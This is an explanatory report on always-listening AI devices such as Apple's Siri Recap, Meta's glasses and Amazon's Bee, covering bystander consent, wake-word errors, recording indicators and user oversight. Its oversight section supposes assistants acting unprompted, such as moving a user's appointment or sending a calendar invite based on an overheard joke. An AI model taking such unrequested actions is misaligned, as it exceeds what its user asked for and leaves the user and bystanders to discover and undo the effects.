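# Always-listening AI devices: bystander consent, recording law and user oversight

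## What always-listening assistants are and whom they hear

In December 2025 Panos Panay, the head of Amazon's devices business, told a conference audience that during a family argument over where to eat, he had asked Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant, to remind everyone which restaurants his youngest daughter had suggested. Fortune (2025) reported that Alexa can then book a table on OpenTable, order a delivery or call an Uber.

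Used like this, Alexa is an ambient assistant, meaning an AI assistant that takes input from its surroundings and not only from commands. It runs on an always-listening device, which continuously processes sound from its microphone, whether or not it stores any of it. The device may be a speaker, watch, pair of glasses, pendant or pin. Amazon (2026) uses the phrase "ambient AI" for products that "disappear into the background, always ready" until somebody needs them.

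The wearer is the person who owns and runs the device, even if the device is a kitchen speaker. A bystander is anyone the device picks up who did not set it up, such as a friend across the table, a child or a stranger in the same queue. Bystanders have no practical way to agree to the capture or refuse it. Wearers increasingly have to answer for things an assistant did without being asked, and perhaps without their noticing.

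### Three kinds of device

Most smart speakers wait for a wake word, a spoken phrase such as "Hey Siri" that starts capture. The microphone runs all the time so the software can detect the phrase, but the assistant should receive only what follows it. A button can also start capture, like the one on Meta's glasses that activates the Meta AI assistant.

Other devices capture audio continuously. Bee, an Amazon-owned device worn on the wrist or clipped to a shirt, transcribes its owner's activities through the day and turns the text into recaps and to-do lists, according to The Star's *Amazon has big hopes for wearable AI* (2026). The wearer gives one instruction, at setup, and from then on the device picks up the speech of everyone within range of its microphone.

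Apple's newest watches fall somewhere between the two. According to Apple, the Siri Recap feature listens to conversation on a schedule the wearer sets by time or place ("only at work", for instance), and an AI model later writes summaries of it. A companion feature, Live Rewind, shows the last 15 seconds of speech as text when the wearer double-presses the watch's crown. That speech came before the press, so the watch must already have been holding the sound in a rolling buffer, a short memory in which new audio keeps overwriting the old.

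Some devices have an assistant that also acts unprompted, taking steps based on its own inference that nobody requested. Panay's restaurant question was an ordinary command, because he asked it. How much unprompted action matters depends on the step. Amazon advertises Alexa+, the newer version of Alexa, as offering information before the owner asks for it, and the owner can dismiss unwanted information at a glance. T3's *Amazon is turning Bee's wearable into a proactive 'second brain'* reports that Bee has gained "actions" that draft emails and create calendar invites. A draft has no effect until somebody sends it, but an invite that has been sent is already in another person's calendar. Software agents already take unprompted steps in people's online accounts, and a microphone lets them act on conversations in the room as well.

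A single product can behave in all of these ways. A watch can wait for "Hey Siri" in the morning and take notes in the afternoon. An update can also turn a note-taking device into one that sends messages to people, which is roughly what Amazon has been doing with Bee. The device looks the same to bystanders throughout.

### What is on sale, in beta or planned

Apple's Watch Series 12, from $399, and Watch Ultra 4, at $799, went on sale on 18 September 2026, TechSpot reported. They did not include Siri Recap and Live Rewind, which reached developers on 3 November in the first beta of watchOS 27.3, according to Six Colors' *Siri Recap and Live Rewind debut in watchOS beta* (2026). On 22 November, Espósito's *5 iOS 27.3 changes coming to your Apple devices by 2027* (2026) still listed both features as coming with the finished release. In early December 2026, most owners of these watches therefore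 had the hardware for taking notes on conversations but not yet the feature. Apple will offer it in English first and only to adults. It will not be available in the EU at first, or in China at all.

*Newsom vetoes measure that would have penalized the use of smart glasses* (Austin, 2026), an Associated Press report, puts 2025 sales of Meta's Ray-Ban glasses at more than 7 million. That count, from Meta's manufacturing partner EssilorLuxottica, also includes Oakley frames, according to UploadVR's *Meta & EssilorLuxottica Sold 7 Million Smart Glasses In 2025* (2026). It brought the total since October 2023 to about 9 million, so more than three quarters of those pairs were sold in 2025. In January 2026 the two companies were discussing capacity for 20 million or more pairs a year by the end of 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Seeks Doubling of Ray-Ban AI-Glasses Output on Demand* (2026).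 Capacity may exceed sales, and sales don't measure how much the glasses listen, because their assistant waits for the wearer to call it up. The glasses have a camera and several microphones, and the current range starts at $299.

Amazon bought Bee in July 2025 for an undisclosed sum (Oreskovic, 2025). In January 2026, the Bee device cost $50 and had no screen or camera. Amazon was then working to make it more proactive and hinted at a larger revamp.

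There are also many smaller products besides these three. Reuters' *From smart glasses to AI pins* (2026) described makers trying out pins, pendants and voice recorders that attach magnetically to a phone, partly in the hope that one of these forms will arouse less suspicion than glasses with a camera. Some of these firms were selling faster to businesses than to consumers. According to press reports that September, Meta itself was about to show glasses without a camera. The suspicion predates these products. Two earlier attempts at a wearable assistant, Google Glass and the Humane AI Pin, failed.

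Information about OpenAI's speaker comes from press reports, nearly all of which trace back to Bloomberg, whose sources asked not to be named. In July, Horne (2026), in *OpenAI's first hardware device sounds half-speaker, half-robot*, relayed their description of a movable, screenless speaker with a camera and other sensors to take in its surroundings, and access to personal information such as its owner's emails. It would respond to messages, run household appliances and, with time, anticipate what the owner needs. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*, OpenAI internally calls it a computer built for AI rather than a speaker, and it has mechanical parts that move on their own to make it seem alive. By August, reports had added that the device would be doughnut-shaped, cost $300 to $400 and have lights that come on when it is listening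 (TechSpot, *OpenAI's mysterious ChatGPT device is a $300+ doughnut-shaped smart speaker*, 2026).

OpenAI reportedly aimed to show the speaker in 2026 and sell it in 2027, but a lawsuit could upset that timetable. Apple accuses OpenAI of using Apple employees to obtain hardware secrets and has asked a judge to bar it from using any of those secrets while the case runs. OpenAI answered that request at the end of August, according to Axios' *Apple, OpenAI legal fight keeps escalating. How we got here* (2026). The details may well change before the speaker goes on sale. If the reported design survives, the speaker will be the clearest case so far of a device designed from the start to act unprompted, and it will pick up images of visitors as well as their voices.

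### What the devices are good for

People forget what they agreed to, and taking notes gets in the way of talking. Apple presents Siri Recap as a way to stay in the conversation and jog the memory later, and Bee's to-do lists meet the same need. Apple warns that a summary may omit important details or get them wrong, and tells wearers to confirm anything that matters with the people involved. The warning includes no error rate, so buyers cannot tell how often to expect mistakes.

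Always-listening devices can make deaf and hard-of-hearing people safer. Sound Recognition, on the same watches, detects sirens, alarms and doorbells and alerts the wearer even when the phone is elsewhere. But detecting an alarm doesn't require capturing anyone's words, so this benefit does little to justify summarising conversations. Live Rewind is a better justification. Apple markets it to anyone who missed something, and people who regularly miss the end of a sentence would presumably use it more than most.

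Blind people have found uses for the camera. Meta (2025) reports that rehabilitation centres for blind American veterans issue its Ray-Ban glasses, and that wearers use them to connect to volunteers from the service Be My Eyes, who see through the camera and talk them through shopping for groceries or cooking a meal. Meta sells the glasses, but a centre that issues them has made its own judgement about their usefulness. Hands-free use also appeals to anyone with wet hands or a child on one arm. Panay made a similar everyday argument for Alexa, saying that people can settle a question without pulling out their phones and starting to scroll.

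These benefits matter, and an outright ban would take them away from the people who depend on the devices most. But the benefits go mainly to the wearer, while the drawbacks of recording fall largely on other people.

### Wearer, bystander and company

The wearer knows better than anyone else when the device is on. Siri Recap stays off until the wearer enables it, and the watch then notifies them whenever a scheduled session starts or stops. Six Colors reported that a reminder on the phone at the end of the day points to the new summaries. The wearer can read, edit, delete or export them, but cannot check a doubtful line against the audio because Apple keeps none.

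Bystanders know only what they can see or hear at the time. When Live Rewind is used, the watch chimes, even in silent mode, and shows a microphone symbol. Siri Recap's notices go to the wearer, and Apple relies on wearers' tact, asking them to "consider those around you" where a conversation might be private. A summary may name someone mentioned in the conversation, but that person cannot read or delete it. Six Colors judged that the two features "walk right up to the edge" of making the watch a device for covert recording. Tom Mainelli of the research firm IDC was less critical in Axios' *Apple bets on "ambient AI" without the always-recording baggage*. He saw Apple walking "a fine line" between always-listening computing and respect for privacy, though he was referring to the user's privacy rather than the bystander's.

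The company's engineers choose what the software extracts from the sound, how long a summary lasts, which sensitive details the filters should drop and whether anyone nearby gets a signal. Apple and Amazon both say that they cannot read the results. Apple says that no recording exists for anybody to demand, and Amazon says that since it took over Bee, only customers can open their transcripts and summaries, unless they choose to share them. If these descriptions are accurate, the companies know almost nothing of what people said, even though they control almost everything about how it is captured. The descriptions are the companies' own, although Apple invites outside security experts to check its claims about the servers that write the summaries.

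### Two problems and where they meet

The consent problem arises as soon as the device captures somebody's words, even if the assistant only writes an accurate note for the wearer alone. A colleague who complains about the boss to someone running Siri Recap has no say in whether the complaint enters a summary, and quite possibly doesn't know there will be one. The wearer could ask everyone's permission at a dinner for four, but it is hard to imagine anyone trying on a train, where the people nearby change at every stop. Some venue owners no longer leave the matter to individuals. Reuters reported that several British venues, including the pub chain Wetherspoon, have restricted Meta's glasses.

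Oversight concerns what a device does, so it matters even when the user is alone. Imagine a woman who lives alone with a speaker that reads her email, infers that she will miss the dentist and moves the appointment. The speaker has overheard nobody, but she still has to learn that the appointment has moved, judge whether that was sensible, and change it back before another patient takes the slot. Supervision is meaningful only if she can do all of this in time, and a device without a screen makes it harder for her even to learn of the change. Better ways of obtaining consent would not help her, and a button on her phone for approving each action would not help a visitor who did not want the speaker listening.

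The problems of bystander consent and user oversight overlap when an assistant acts on what a bystander said. Suppose a friend of the wearer suggests over lunch, half joking, that the two of them go to Lisbon in May, and an assistant with Bee's new abilities creates a calendar invite for the trip. The friend never agreed to have the remark treated as an instruction, and the wearer never asked for the invite, but it carries her name, so she has to explain it.

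A protection for bystanders can make this worse. To protect people nearby, Apple leaves speaker attribution (matching words to the person who said them) out of its summaries, so a line about sending the contract by Monday could record the wearer's promise or the other side's. A wearer who reads the line that evening will probably remember which, but an assistant acting on it would have to guess. The bystander could have corrected a wrong guess at once, but may not know that a device was listening.

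## How a device decides when to listen and what to keep

To produce a Siri Recap summary, software picks out speech from the sound reaching a microphone, holds it briefly, turns it into text and shortens the text. Errors at one step carry into the next. At each step, the maker can also delete material it no longer needs, and makers differ a good deal in how much they delete.

### Detecting a wake word or a conversation

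Full speech recognition uses a lot of power, so makers of small devices put a simpler detector in front of it. The detector scores a short stretch of sound, perhaps a second long. If the score passes a threshold, the next stage starts. Otherwise, new sound overwrites the old.

A smart speaker's detector scores how closely a sound resembles the wake word. TechRadar points out that phones and watches already work this way. A false accept occurs when the detector fires although nobody said the wake word, which causes a misactivation. If somebody says the wake word and the device doesn't respond, the error is called a false reject.

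If engineers lower the detection threshold, the device catches more mumbled commands but also responds to more phrases that only sound similar. Raising it reduces these false accepts but causes more false rejects, so the owner has to repeat herself. An owner notices a false reject at once, but a false accept may go unnoticed, and the speech it captures may well be a visitor's. A company that tunes its detector by customer complaints will probably hear much more about false rejects.

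Some devices pass a suspected wake word to a larger model for a second check. If that model runs on the company's servers, the audio has left the house before the check can reject it.

Siri Recap's detector has a much broader target. 9to5Mac's *Apple details how Apple Watch's new Audio Intelligence features work* quotes Apple's privacy paper, which describes a "lightweight AI model" that detects only whether a conversation has started nearby and transcribes nothing. The familiar kind of false accept matters far less here because any speech in range counts as a correct detection, including a stranger's voice and, in effect, a radio presenter's. A false reject leaves a gap in the notes that the wearer may never discover.

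Apple describes no such detector for Live Rewind, where sound flows from the microphone into the rolling buffer.

### How small error rates add up

A wake-word detector that is almost always right can still misfire often, because it makes so many decisions. Suppose, for illustration, that it makes one decision a second for 16 hours a day, or 57,600 decisions a day. If it wrongly fires once in every 100,000 decisions, it will misfire about 0.6 times a day on average. Across 10 million devices, that is about 5.8 million misfires a day.

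If errors are independent, a single household has a 1 − e<sup>−0.576</sup>, or about 44 per cent, chance of at least one misactivation on a given day, and about a 98 per cent chance over a week. The share of activations that are false depends on how often the owner uses the device. If she gives 20 commands a day and the detector catches all of them, about one activation in 36 is false. If she gives two, more than one in five is false, and if nobody talks to the speaker, as may happen in a guest room, all of them are.

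In *When Speakers Are All Ears*, Dubois, Kolcun, Mandalari and colleagues (2020) measured how often popular smart speakers in the United States and Britain activate by mistake. They needed long stretches of conversation that they could replay exactly, so they played the speakers two rounds of 134 hours of television from 12 shows. In some cases they observed 0.95 misactivations an hour, or 1.43 for every 10,000 words. On some devices, a tenth of the misactivations lasted at least 10 seconds, long enough to take in a couple of sentences.

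At one decision a second, 0.95 misactivations an hour would mean one error in about every 3,800 decisions, roughly 26 times the rate in the illustration. Over 16 hours, that would produce about 15 misactivations. But few homes have television dialogue running all day, so the rate per word is a better guide. If 20,000 words are spoken within earshot in a day, the per-word rate gives about three misactivations.

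Schönherr, Golla, Eisenhofer and colleagues (2020), in *Unacceptable, where is my privacy?*, looked for sounds that activate smart speakers by accident. They played television shows, news and other recordings to 11 speakers from eight manufacturers, and searched a pronouncing dictionary for words that sound similar to each wake word. They found hundreds of accidental triggers, including everyday words such as "unacceptable" and "election", which both activated Alexa. A news programme about an election can set off speakers in many homes on the same evening, so some days would have far more accidental activations than the average of 0.6.

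Both studies tested smart speakers from six years ago, so their rates may not hold for current ones. They are also of little use for judging Siri Recap, because its important errors occur later, when software chooses among the conversations that pass the detector.

### From sound to text on the watch and phone

Apple puts the buffer in the Secure Exclave, a compartment of the watch's S11 chip that the hardware isolates from the operating system, apps and the wearer. The compartment holds sound just long enough to pass it on. For Live Rewind, the buffer holds the last 15 seconds of sound, according to Privacy Guides' *New "Siri Recap" Feature for Apple Watches Can Create Summaries* (2026), so even somebody who broke into it could take no more than that.

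The watch then encrypts the audio, sends it over a protected Bluetooth connection to a matching compartment in the paired iPhone, and deletes its own copy. WIRED, which received the privacy paper from Apple, reports that if the phone is out of reach when the wearer calls up Live Rewind, the transfer fails and the watch still deletes the audio. Siri Recap has similar safeguards. If a transfer fails, the wearer loses some notes, but nobody is exposed. The encryption keys work only on the wearer's own devices and change over time, so someone who steals the watch should get nothing from it.

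On the phone, speech recognition turns the audio into a transcript. Noise, accents and unfamiliar names cause mistakes. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute comes to 9,000 words, and a recogniser that gets 95 per cent of them right (another illustrative figure) gets 450 wrong. Most of those mistakes do no harm, but changing "can't" to "can" reverses the meaning of a sentence. The phone deletes the audio once it has the text, so nobody can check the transcript against it later.

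According to Apple's description of Siri Recap's processing, the phone transcribes the audio and then condenses "the conversation transcript", so a transcript exists briefly, though nobody can open it. Yet Apple tells customers that the feature doesn't produce a transcript, presumably meaning that it never delivers one. Six Colors' *Should your Apple Watch always be listening?* (2026) likewise reported that the watch makes none.

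A language model on the phone condenses the transcript, a step Apple designed to cut the text to less than half its length. The model removes filler, repetition and anything suggestive of tone, and keeps the topics. The condensed version of the hour's talk could still run to more than 4,000 words, enough for a detailed account of the conversation.

Removing tone gives speakers some protection, because the text no longer shows who was close to tears. It can also make a joke look serious. The friend who half-jokingly proposed Lisbon in May could seem to have meant it, and an assistant that creates calendar invites would have lost the best clue that she didn't quite.

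Before anything leaves the phone, a final model screens the text for potentially harmful terms. Apple also designed the summaries to omit financial data, government identity numbers, login details and some personal identifiers, but warns that the automated filters may miss some of this. Apple's published examples of what it filters out don't include diagnoses or marital arguments, which lack the recognisable formats of card numbers and passwords.

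With Live Rewind, the phone transcribes the 15 seconds of audio, deletes the recording and sends the text back to the watch without condensing it. The wearer can therefore read what somebody said word for word, except where the speech recogniser made errors.

### In the cloud and back

Up to this point, everything happens on two devices the wearer owns. To get a summary, the phone encrypts the condensed text and sends it to Private Cloud Compute, the servers that run Apple's larger AI models. Apple promises to store nothing there. According to WIRED, the phone also sends information about what is playing on the device, calendar data, labels such as "home" or "school", the city, state and country, and categories such as "grocery store", but no precise location. Apple says the calendar helps the model choose a title and the playback data helps it tell a podcast from a conversation. This context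 can also link a bystander's remark to a particular meeting.

The servers must decrypt the text to work on it, so Privacy Guides considers this step distinctly less secure than processing everything on the phone. Apple invites outside researchers to inspect the servers, and one has already found a flaw. According to Six Colors, Apple paid him $150,000, its highest bounty. The payment is good evidence that the outside inspection is real, but the servers had a serious flaw while Apple was vouching for them.

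*Apple's AI pitch will live or die by its privacy promise* (Preston, 2026) reported in June that Apple was expanding the system to run on Google's servers as well, and that Apple still described cloud processing as being as private as processing on the device. Apple's support page for the watch features doesn't specify whose servers handle Siri Recap. Owners can do some checking themselves, because Apple lets them export a log of the requests their devices send to Private Cloud Compute, including requests that start on a watch, but bystanders have no such log.

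The model on the servers writes a title and a short summary from the condensed text and the context. It can omit an important point or join two unrelated remarks. Apple also sets daily limits on features that use its servers, so a wearer's notes could stop partway through a day of meetings.

The servers encrypt the finished summary, send it back and delete their copy. The summary then stays in the Siri app and, if the wearer uses iCloud with two-factor authentication and a device passcode, syncs between devices in a form that Apple cannot read. In September, Axios reported that summaries are deleted automatically after seven days unless the wearer saves them. Apple's November support page is less clear. It says in one sentence that summaries are deleted "if you take no action", but in the next that wearers *can set* them to delete after up to seven days. The second wording could mean that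 summaries are kept by default, and most people never change a setting.

Either way, the wearer can keep a summary indefinitely. Deleting it from the Siri app removes it from all synced devices but does not delete copies exported to another app or pasted into an email.

### Whose conversation ends up in the notes

A detector that reacts to any speech will pick up a lot of speech unrelated to the wearer. Apple says that Siri Recap favours conversations the wearer takes part in over those of people passing by, and uses signals such as the length and intelligibility of the speech to tell them apart. Siri Recap also pauses while the wearer is listening to something through headphones or has noise cancellation turned on in Apple's earbuds.

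Cox (2026), in *With the New Apple Watch, Everyone Will Record What Everyone Says*, tested this for the news site 404 Media. He installed the beta software, set Siri Recap to run all day and wore a Series 12 watch over the Thanksgiving weekend and into the following week. A café barista told him how he had got a new video game cheaply. About ten minutes later, without the barista's knowledge, a summary that included this appeared on Cox's watch and phone.

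Cox then sat down in a corner to write. The barista went on talking to other customers, and the watch summarised those conversations too: holiday plans, what a group of friends had done while drunk, the city where somebody's girlfriend's family lived. Cox had not consciously heard some of these details. At home, the watch summarised his partner's therapy session, including specifics, and parts of a phone call the partner took in another room.

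Cox concluded that the feature doesn't do what Apple says it does. That is hard to dispute for the therapy session and the phone call, but the café is more complicated because Apple describes two different rules. It says the feature favours conversations that the wearer takes part in, and also the conversation "most audible to you". Apple's example of the second rule is a lecture in a quiet room, where the watch is meant to summarise somebody the wearer never speaks to. Audio of a barista talking clearly and at length while the wearer types in silence is much like audio of a lecture, so the software may have been doing roughly what Apple designed it to do.

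If so, a bug fix won't solve the problem. Length and clarity show how well the microphone picked up the speech, not whether the wearer was part of the conversation. The watch could learn the wearer's voice and discard conversations in which that voice never appears. This would have removed the café customers' conversations, but not the barista's conversation with Cox. It would also lose the notes from any lecture in which the wearer didn't speak.

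Apple chose not to train Siri Recap on the wearer's voice. *New Apple Watch Listens to Every Intimate Conversation* (Tangermann, 2026) relays a test by Victoria Song of The Verge, who attributes some of the feature's strangest summaries to that choice. Her watch summarised TikTok videos she was watching on her phone as if they were events in her own life. Playback data is supposed to prevent this, so either the data never reached the model or the model used it poorly. Leaving out voice recognition and speaker labels protects people from being identified, but in this case it also makes the software worse at ignoring people who aren't part of the wearer's conversations.

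Rijo (2026), in *Apple blocks under-18s from Apple Watch features that listen to conversations*, noted the minimum age of 18 on Apple's November page. That limit restricts only who can switch the features on. Apple describes no filter for children's voices, so a parent's watch can summarise what a ten-year-old says at breakfast.

Cox was one person testing beta software for a few days, on the setting that captures the most. He could see what the watch had summarised but not how many conversations it had ignored, so his article gives no error rate. Apple may improve the selection before the public release. A schedule limited to office hours would have kept his partner's weekend out of the notes, but it would have done less to protect colleagues at the next desk.

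### Audio, transcript and summary

Apple's design produces five forms of a conversation, four of them as steps toward a Siri Recap summary. Apple says that "no recording exists", but whether that reassures people depends on which form they are worried about.

| Form | What it preserves | Where it exists | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Words, voices, tone and background sound | Secure Exclaves of the watch and iPhone | Until the iPhone has transcribed it |
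| Transcript | Nearly all the words | The iPhone's Secure Exclave | Until the iPhone has condensed it |
| Condensed text | The topics, in less than half the words | iPhone, then Private Cloud Compute | On the servers, until they return the summary |
| Summary | Main points, including names that people mentioned | The Siri app on the wearer's devices | Up to seven days if the wearer sets that limit, or for good if saved |
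| Live Rewind snippet | Up to 15 seconds, word for word | The watch's display, or the Siri app if saved | About 30 seconds after the display dims, unless the wearer saves it or asks Siri about it |

Other makers keep data from much earlier stages of processing. Many smart speakers upload the audio that follows a wake word, even when they detect the word by mistake. Axios contrasted Apple's approach with AI transcription gadgets that record entire conversations. Bee falls somewhere in between, since its owner gets summaries but can also open the transcripts behind them.

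The more a device keeps of what it hears, the easier its output is to check. Bee's owner can look up a doubtful line in the transcript, and the owner of a recorder can play back the sound. A Siri Recap user has only the summary. After two weeks of testing, MacRumors concluded in *Siri Recap Hands-On* (2026) that the privacy safeguards limit the feature's usefulness.

Apple's claim about audio is strong if the system works as described. A recording captures a person's voice and mood as well as their words, and is hard for the speaker to deny. In *Apple's Audio Intelligence turns your watch into something that listens all day*, Fortuna (2026), who extracts data from Apple devices for a living, expects that neither a subpoena nor a full copy of the device's storage would turn up an audio file from the watch or phone. He contrasts this with a smart speaker that sends raw clips to the cloud, where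 the owner has to trust the company to delete them on time. He would also verify the claim "we don't have access" before believing it, and credits Apple with publishing enough detail to make that possible.

Apple doesn't hold the keys to the synced summaries, so a court order to Apple should produce nothing readable. An order to the wearer or a search of an unlocked phone might well produce the summaries. Privacy Guides also points to malware, since an attacker who gets into the phone could read a week of summaries at once. A jealous partner who knows the passcode could do the same without malware. All of these people could learn what was said without obtaining a recording, and a saved Live Rewind snippet would give them somebody's exact words.

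Apple compares a summary to notes a person might jot down after a conversation. The comparison is fair for a meeting the wearer attended, but not for the café, because nobody can jot down notes on a conversation they didn't notice. People who take notes also choose what to write down, whereas Siri Recap writes the summary first and the wearer has to delete anything they don't want to keep.

Weinstein (2026), in *Legal status of Apple's new watch audio "collection" feature looks problematic*, pointed out on the day of the announcement that some state laws cover eavesdropping as well as recording. A summary can do a bystander much of the damage of a recording without offering the same defence. If the watch wrongly summarises the barista's description of a sale as a boast about cheating a shop, he cannot ask anyone to play back what he said.

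## What lights and chimes tell the people nearby

The barista in Cox's test might have kept the story of his cheap video game to himself if he had known that the watch was taking notes. A recording indicator, which can be a light, a sound or a display, should let people nearby know when a device is capturing something. They must notice the indicator and understand what it means. It must come on whenever the device captures something and stay off otherwise. It must also come on early enough for people to hold back a remark, move away or object.

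A recording light informs only the people who both notice it and know what it means. If half the people in a room notice the light, and half of those know what it means, only a quarter learn from it that a device is recording them.

### Noticing a light and knowing what it means

Most of the research concerns lights on cameras. Meta's glasses have a white light on the front of the frame, which Meta (2026) calls the capture LED. It blinks briefly for a photo and keeps blinking during a video. Meta says it tested the brightness to make the light visible in daylight, and that people already know such lights from laptop cameras.

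Laptop webcam lights are a discouraging precedent, because people often miss them. In *Somebody's Watching Me?* (2015), Portnoff, Lee and colleagues told 98 people that the study was about how people perform tasks on a computer. While the participants read, wrote an essay, played a game or watched a talk on a laptop, its webcam made a ten-second recording and a blue light came on beside the lens. Asked afterwards whether anything unexpected had happened, 28 per cent mentioned the light or the camera, and 45 per cent ticked the light when given a list of possible events. Only 5 per cent ticked it for a later task, done on paper in front of the same laptop.

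The webcam's footage supports these answers. Among participants who let the researchers use their recordings, 49 per cent looked at the camera during the computer task, all within the first four of the ten seconds that the light was on.

Of the 44 people who ticked the box for the light, 20 did not tick the one saying that the webcam had begun recording. Some may have ticked one box and stopped, but Portnoff and colleagues suspect that many had not understood the light. In a follow-up with 81 people, the researchers showed some of them a large, blinking red camera symbol on the screen as well as the light. During the computer task, 93 per cent noticed the symbol, compared with 41 per cent for the light alone. But only 25 per cent of the people who had the symbol reported that the webcam was recording, no better than the 38 per cent among those who had just the light. Several remembered seeing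 red arrows or shapes.

Someone talking face to face with a wearer of smart glasses looks almost straight at the light, and may be more likely to notice it than the people at the laptops. Those further away are more like the people filling in the paper questionnaire, within range of the lens but busy with something else. *Smart Glasses for Ubiquitous Computing* (2026), a survey of the research, describes a two-week diary study in which 15 wearers reported that glare, distance, crowds and unfamiliarity made the lights hard for others to notice or interpret. The study relied on the wearers' impressions and did not count how many bystanders saw the light. *Wearable AR in Everyday Contexts* (2025), an analysis of YouTube videos, found that owners of Meta's glasses complained that the light was too subtle in daylight and that people expect a recording light to be red.

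People can notice a device's light without understanding what it means. *Analyzing the Use of Camera Glasses in the Wild* (2019) reports that an owner of Snap's Spectacles, which have a ring of light, said somebody was asking what the light was in most clips of people. The question at least gave the wearer a reason to explain.

In *Mind the Gap*, Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) surveyed 293 bystanders and 232 current or potential wearers in mainland China. Only 41 per cent of the bystanders and 35 per cent of the wearers thought an LED was sufficient. Respondents complained that the lights were too small, disappeared in bright surroundings, meant nothing to people who didn't know them and were easy to block. European regulators have raised similar doubts about Meta's light. But the survey measured opinions, and every respondent had first seen photographs of the LED and read an explanation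 of it, so it cannot show how many passers-by would recognise the light unaided.

Koelle, Wolf and Boll looked for alternatives to LEDs in *Beyond LED status lights* (2018). In *Rethinking Privacy Indicators in Extended Reality* (2025), Bukhari, Sajid and colleagues report that their participants found LEDs too subtle and strongly preferred a physical shutter, because people can see that a covered lens cannot film. *PrivacEye* (2018) describes a prototype with a shutter that works like an eyelid, which people can understand without instructions and a wearer cannot fake.

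All of these results concern cameras. A camera needs a line of sight, so people can see whether it is pointing at them and whether something covers it. A microphone has no lens to watch, and it picks up people behind the wearer, who cannot see a light on the front of the frame. Cox's watch picked up a phone call in another room. A smaller share of the people affected would therefore probably see a listening light than see a camera light.

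Sound suits a microphone better than light does because it goes round corners, as speech does. The people who can hear a chime are therefore roughly the people the device can pick up, although a quiet chime won't carry as far as a raised voice. In Wang and colleagues' survey, 72 per cent of bystanders and 59 per cent of wearers wanted sound alerts. Bukhari and colleagues asked seven students to rate five imagined indicators, and found that lights and screens alone scored poorly when the bystander was busy with something else. This is weak evidence, because the students only read descriptions and the researchers had calculated that they needed 28 participants. Meta says that making its glasses' shutter sound audible at a distance is impractical.

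### Whether people can trust the light

Wearers can't switch off the capture LED on Meta's glasses, so some covered it. The second generation stopped filming when it detected a covered light, and some people then altered or destroyed the light. In July 2026 Meta announced that the camera would also stop working if the glasses detected this kind of damage. The update is mandatory and applies to the Ray-Ban, Oakley and Meta-branded models, according to Road to VR's *Meta Closes Smart Glasses Privacy Loophole With New Camera-Killing Update*. In *Meta Moved Its Capture LED Check*, Kuo (2026) reported in late August that the glasses would now check the light throughout a recording, not only at the start. Meta also removes advertisements for tampering services and takes legal action against people who sell the services.

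Alex Himel, Meta's head of wearables, estimated that owners had tampered with fewer than one in a thousand of the glasses sold (Capelouto, *Meta disables cameras on thousands of tampered smart glasses*, September 2026). For the roughly 9 million pairs sold by the end of 2025, that would mean at most about 9,000. The estimate presumably leaves out any tampering that Meta's software misses. Himel called the contest with people who tamper with the glasses a "cat and mouse game" that he doesn't expect to end.

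Samsung's planned glasses will also have an LED and won't record if something blocks it, according to Farooqui (2026), in *Samsung's smartglasses promise privacy, but won't escape this legal minefield*. Farooqui expects people to look for ways around that too.

Capelouto says an owner whose camera no longer works is left with expensive Bluetooth headphones. Such headphones have microphones, and PPC Land (2026) points out that Meta did not explain in its July statement how the glasses handle audio. A wearer who destroys the light may therefore lose the camera but keep a device that can listen.

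Even an intact light doesn't show everything the glasses do. Meta says that it blinks when the glasses capture something for the wearer's gallery. MacRumors' *Meta's 'Super Sensing' Prototype Glasses Quietly Record Everything* (2026) reports that nothing lights up when AI analyses the wearer's surroundings. A bystander who sees a dark LED can therefore conclude that the wearer isn't saving a photo or video, but not that the glasses are idle. People may well assume that they are idle anyway. Portnoff and colleagues cite research showing that many people take the padlock symbol in web browsers to mean that the website is secure, when it shows only that the connection is.

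Even so, the light is worth having. Some people go to the trouble of destroying it, which suggests that it sometimes gets in their way. It can also work without everyone noticing it. If each of ten people near a wearer has only a 5 per cent chance of noticing the light, the rate in the paper task, and their chances are independent, the probability that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or about 40 per cent. That person can alert the others. Anyone planning to film strangers secretly has to consider this risk. The deterrent is much weaker in a conversation between two people, where only one person could notice.

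An indicator can also support good manners. When Wang and colleagues asked what would motivate wearers to protect other people's privacy, 77 per cent of bystanders and 62 per cent of wearers chose moral responsibility. Avoiding conflict also ranked well above legal requirements. A visible light strengthens both motives, because the wearer knows that others may see it and ask. Meta has begun a campaign on billboards and social media to teach people what the light means. In the Chinese survey, respondents more familiar with smart glasses rated the LED higher, though even current users rated it only about halfway up the scale. A bill in Pennsylvania would require a visible indicator for audio as well as video, according to Android Authority's *Lawmakers push for mandatory smart glasses recording lights*.

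### Apple's chime, and nothing for Siri Recap

Apple's Live Rewind plays a chime aloud from the watch, even if headphones are connected. An animation also fills the display, but few other people will be looking at the wearer's wrist, so they mostly depend on the chime. They will probably hear it in a quiet kitchen, but they may not recognise it, since watches also chime for messages and timers.

The chime also comes late, and nothing signals the buffering before it. After the announcement, Pixel Envy's *Live Rewind Is a Creepy Part of Apple’s Audio Intelligence Suite* suggested that the chime would sound only after the double-press, when the watch had already picked up the words. Six Colors' account of the beta describes the same order. A friend may therefore hear the chime up to 15 seconds after making a remark. The text soon disappears unless the wearer saves it, so she can still ask the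 wearer not to save it.

Siri Recap, which can run all day, has no signal for people nearby. In September, Gizmodo noticed that Apple had announced a chime for Live Rewind, which shows 15 seconds of speech, but had not specified one for Siri Recap. Apple's support page lists protections for people nearby, and the only signals it includes are for Live Rewind.

### Saying it aloud and putting up a sign

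A wearer can make up for this by saying at the start of a meeting that her watch is taking notes. Everyone present then hears it before the discussion begins, and nobody has to work out what a light means. But she has to remember to say it, and she has to know whether a scheduled session has started. Colleagues who arrive late miss the announcement, as do people at the next table in a café.

Wang and colleagues found that 60 per cent of wearers, but only 35 per cent of bystanders, favoured adding verbal notice to the LED. Bystanders were keener than wearers on sound alerts and on notifications sent to their phones. One likely reason is that neither relies on the wearer choosing to tell them.

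A spoken command can unintentionally warn people nearby that a device is recording. *VueBuds* (2026), a paper about earbuds with cameras, cites earlier research in which bystanders did not realise that a tap on smart glasses started a recording unless they also heard a verbal cue. An assistant that listens on a schedule needs no command, so people nearby do not get this warning.

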